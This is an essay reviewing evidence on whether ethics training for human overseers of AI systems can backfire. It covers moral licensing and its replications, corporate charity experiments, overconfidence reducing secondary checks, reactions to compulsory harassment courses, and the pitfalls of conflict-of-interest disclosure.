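Even good teaching could backfire through moral licensing, in which feeling virtuous makes people more willing to behave badly. In the original 2001 experiment, people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a White applicant for the next. By analogy, an overseer who has just earned an ethics certificate might approve a doubtful request because she feels she has already shown that she is careful.

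A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues put the average moral licensing effect at 0.31, about as large as the benefit of many ethics courses. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* later applied two statistical corrections for publication bias (studies that find no effect are less likely to be published), and one of them removed the effect entirely.

The effect has also replicated poorly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the hiring experiment with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect in a scenario about ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction in one about gender.

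In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) reran a random sample of published studies with two and a half times as many people. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings, but it appeared in only 2 of the 25 findings from the new experiments, and in one of those only marginally. Another 18 showed nothing clear, and 5 showed the opposite effect, *moral consistency*, in which a good deed leads to more good deeds. Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the new experiments.

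All of these replications took place online, which may have affected their results. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which other people could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After a correction for publication bias, licensing was fairly large when participants were observed and absent when they were not.

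| Estimate | Size of licensing effect (negative = consistency) |
|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 |
| The same literature, two corrections for publication bias | −0.05 and 0.18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ethnicity scenario | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues, gender scenario | −0.50 to −0.38 |
| Rotella and colleagues, participants observed | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues, participants unobserved | −0.01 |

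Rotella and colleagues conclude that moral licensing works through reputation, because a lapse does less damage once other people think well of you. This would explain why replications fail online, where nobody is watching the participants. But the observed and unobserved experiments probably differed in other ways, and no correction for publication bias is reliable when the underlying studies are this small. A large experiment that randomly assigned people to be watched or not would be much more convincing.

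Licensing could affect an AI overseer only if taking the course felt like a good deed and that feeling lasted until she made a decision. No study here has tested either condition, and the first is doubtful if her employer made her take the course. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which recent good deeds led to licensing and distant ones to consistency, but they stress that researchers don't understand well when each occurs. If Rotella and colleagues are right about reputation, the course is riskier when she displays a certificate for it, because others will see it as a sign that she can be trusted.

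### A firm's gift to charity

The most striking evidence of licensing in the workplace comes from an experiment on corporate charity. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired people online to transcribe images. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* explains that the researchers paid part of the wages in advance, so a worker could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. The workers didn't know they were in a study. Some read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes.

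The published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, which covers more than 1,500 workers, reports that the donation increased the number of workers who cheated in these ways by 24%. An earlier version with more than 3,000 workers put the increase at 20%. Because List and Momeni controlled who heard about the donation, this is good evidence that the message caused the increase. In a second experiment, cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage to charity and by 53% when they moved 29%, but a pay cut might well provoke cheating even without moral licensing.

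*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports an experiment with the opposite result. The researchers hired online workers to phone businesses for market research and report what happened. They secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who learned about the employer's charitable work lied about 0.65 fewer calls out of five, on average. Signing an honour code had a similar effect (0.54 fewer), and combining the two added little. Neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned.

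The wording may explain the difference. Burbano and Chiles report that the main results in List and Momeni's working paper were significant only when the firm said that it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". That phrase gives the workers some of the credit. Without it, they may have felt that they owed a decent employer honest work. Burbano and Chiles found one hint of licensing in their own data: workers who said they volunteered for charities lied more. However, both groups of workers were alone at their computers, so on Rotella and colleagues' account the transcribers shouldn't have felt licensed at all.

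Neither experiment involved training. If the pattern carries over to training, an employer should be wary of congratulating overseers on how much good they do, and might do better to remind them who depends on their decisions. Ethics courses often end with one message or the other, and it would be easy to compare them by giving each to a randomly chosen half of a class.

### Overconfidence and fewer checks

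Antes and colleagues suggested that overconfidence might explain their results, as students may have left the course too sure that they could handle ethical problems or too impressed with their own ethics. This would fit the decline in seeking help. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and left it for future research to examine.

The closest thing to a test is a randomised experiment on 201 active researchers, reported in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* (Bruton, Brown and colleagues, 2019). About half of the participants spent three to five minutes writing about how they modelled integrity in their work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The others wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 questionable practices, such as changing a study's design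 to please a funder.

Bruton and colleagues expected people who had described their own integrity to become stricter. On a seven-point scale, those people were slightly more willing to use the practices (2.83 against 2.63) and more inclined to rationalise them (2.71 against 2.34). They also saw the practices as a little more defensible, less risky and less harmful. None of the five differences was significant, and they are not independent evidence, because people who answer one such question leniently tend to answer the others leniently too. The experiment was also too small to detect an effect of about 0.2. The results are still a reason to prefer exercises about what could go wrong to exercises about one's own good character.

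Overconfidence from a course would harm AI oversight only if the course raised overseers' confidence more than their ability and confident overseers checked less. The first condition is plausible, given how much students' ratings of their own ability rose after an hour with AI discussants. An employer could test this by asking overseers, before and after a course, how sure they are of each decision on planted requests, and comparing their confidence with their results.

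Colleagues and managers may become overconfident too. Suppose a second person rechecks everything that the overseer in the earlier worked example approves, and catches 40% of the harmful requests she missed. Of 10 harmful requests, the overseer stops 4.4 and the second person stops 2.2. The company then sends her on a course, after which she stops 5.0 herself. If her manager sees the certificate and cancels the second check, the total stopped falls from 6.6 to 5.0, even though the course improved her decisions. This is an inference, since no study cited here has measured whether employers check certified staff less. But it doesn't assume any unusual psychology, and saving on checks is one of the main reasons to want a credential.

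### Resentment of compulsory courses

People may also react against a course that seems to accuse them. The largest body of evidence on this comes from harassment training in American companies. Harassment is hard to measure, partly because training teaches people to recognise and report it, so Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, instead tracked the share of managers who were women at 805 companies from 1971 to 2002. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so a course that reduces harassment should raise that share.

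The share of white women in management fell after courses for ordinary employees, which mostly listed forbidden behaviour and its punishments. The fall was concentrated in workplaces that already had the most women managers. After courses for managers, which taught them to notice trouble and step in, the shares of white, Black and Asian-American women in management rose. In workplaces with few women managers, the share of white women rose by an estimated 16%.

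Dobbin and Kalev think that employees resented being treated as suspects, while managers responded well to being treated as allies. Laboratory studies give this some support. In some, men who had scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass scored even higher after a course on forbidden behaviour.

Companies chose when to introduce these courses, so a firm might have trained its employees because women were already leaving. Dobbin and Kalev compared each firm with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between firms but not for a sudden crisis. However, a crisis would probably have led firms to train managers as well, and manager training was followed by gains, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. The measure is still a very indirect one of conduct, since many things besides harassment affect who becomes a manager.

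The study is weaker evidence about compulsory attendance than about course content, because it compared courses that told people different things, not compulsory courses with voluntary ones. Chicago's compulsory police course clearly changed conduct. In research integrity, people learned less from compulsory courses than from voluntary ones, but this doesn't show that the compulsory courses made their conduct worse.

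For this mechanism to affect AI oversight, overseers would have to feel accused and have some way to act on their resentment. They are unlikely to direct it at an AI agent, but a resentful programmer might approve everything in protest at the course, or a resentful panel member might listen less to the colleague who keeps raising objections. These are guesses, but they are a reason to present overseers as the people who protect the public, which is no harder than opening with a list of penalties. The strongest sign of a hostile reaction to *ethics* training is the lower promotion rate of junior police in Ghana's trained districts, and that reaction seems to have come from the people around the trainees.

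### Declaring a conflict of interest

Ethics courses usually tell people to declare their conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of virtually every policy on such conflicts. For example, an approver who used to work on the product under review would tell the rest of the panel about that work.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers with a financial interest in misleading their clients could become more biased once the clients knew about it, and that the clients didn't discount the advice enough. The researchers proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour and examined both in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). One is moral licensing, in which the adviser feels free to exaggerate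 because the client has been warned. The other is strategic, in which the adviser exaggerates more to offset the discount she expects. Suppose she wants a client to value something worth $100 at $120. She says $120 if the conflict is secret, but $135 if she has disclosed it and expects the client to subtract $15. A client who subtracts only $5 ends up at $130, worse off than if he had never been told about the conflict.

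The strategic explanation doesn't depend on licensing, so the failed replications don't weaken it. But the finding isn't universal. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that other laboratory experiments found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm from disclosure. It argues in response that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In the experiment reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy), advisers who told clients about the value of jars of coins had reputations to protect, and mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse.

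The advisers in these experiments wanted to mislead someone, which most AI overseers presumably don't. Disclosure would do similar harm on an approval panel only if the member with the conflict argued harder for release after declaring it and her colleagues made too little allowance for her bias. Nobody seems to have tested this on such a panel. A rule excluding her from the decision is safer because it removes the conflict. Documentation carries a related risk, because a developer who has listed a model's known faults may feel that users have had fair warning, and an approver may feel the same way about releasing it.

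### How common harm is

Ethics training appears to worsen conduct less often than it has no effect. None of the randomised trials of police officers, civil servants and students found that training worsened behaviour on the trial's main measure. Pooled results for ethics courses in science and business are positive, but they come mostly from written tests. Results from surveys of scientists' behaviour are mixed. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, from Ethiopia, found no significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, and cites some studies in which training seemed to help and others in which it didn't.

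Some individual courses may still do harm. The corrected average effect of research-integrity courses on judgement is 0.33. If we assume that the true effects of individual courses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3, about one course in seven would make judgement worse.

The more credible signs of harm also appeared in outcomes that few evaluators measure, such as how often people ask for help and what happens to their careers. An employer testing an ethics course for AI overseers could add two cheap measures: how often overseers consult a colleague before approving a request, and whether managers keep checking the overseers' work.
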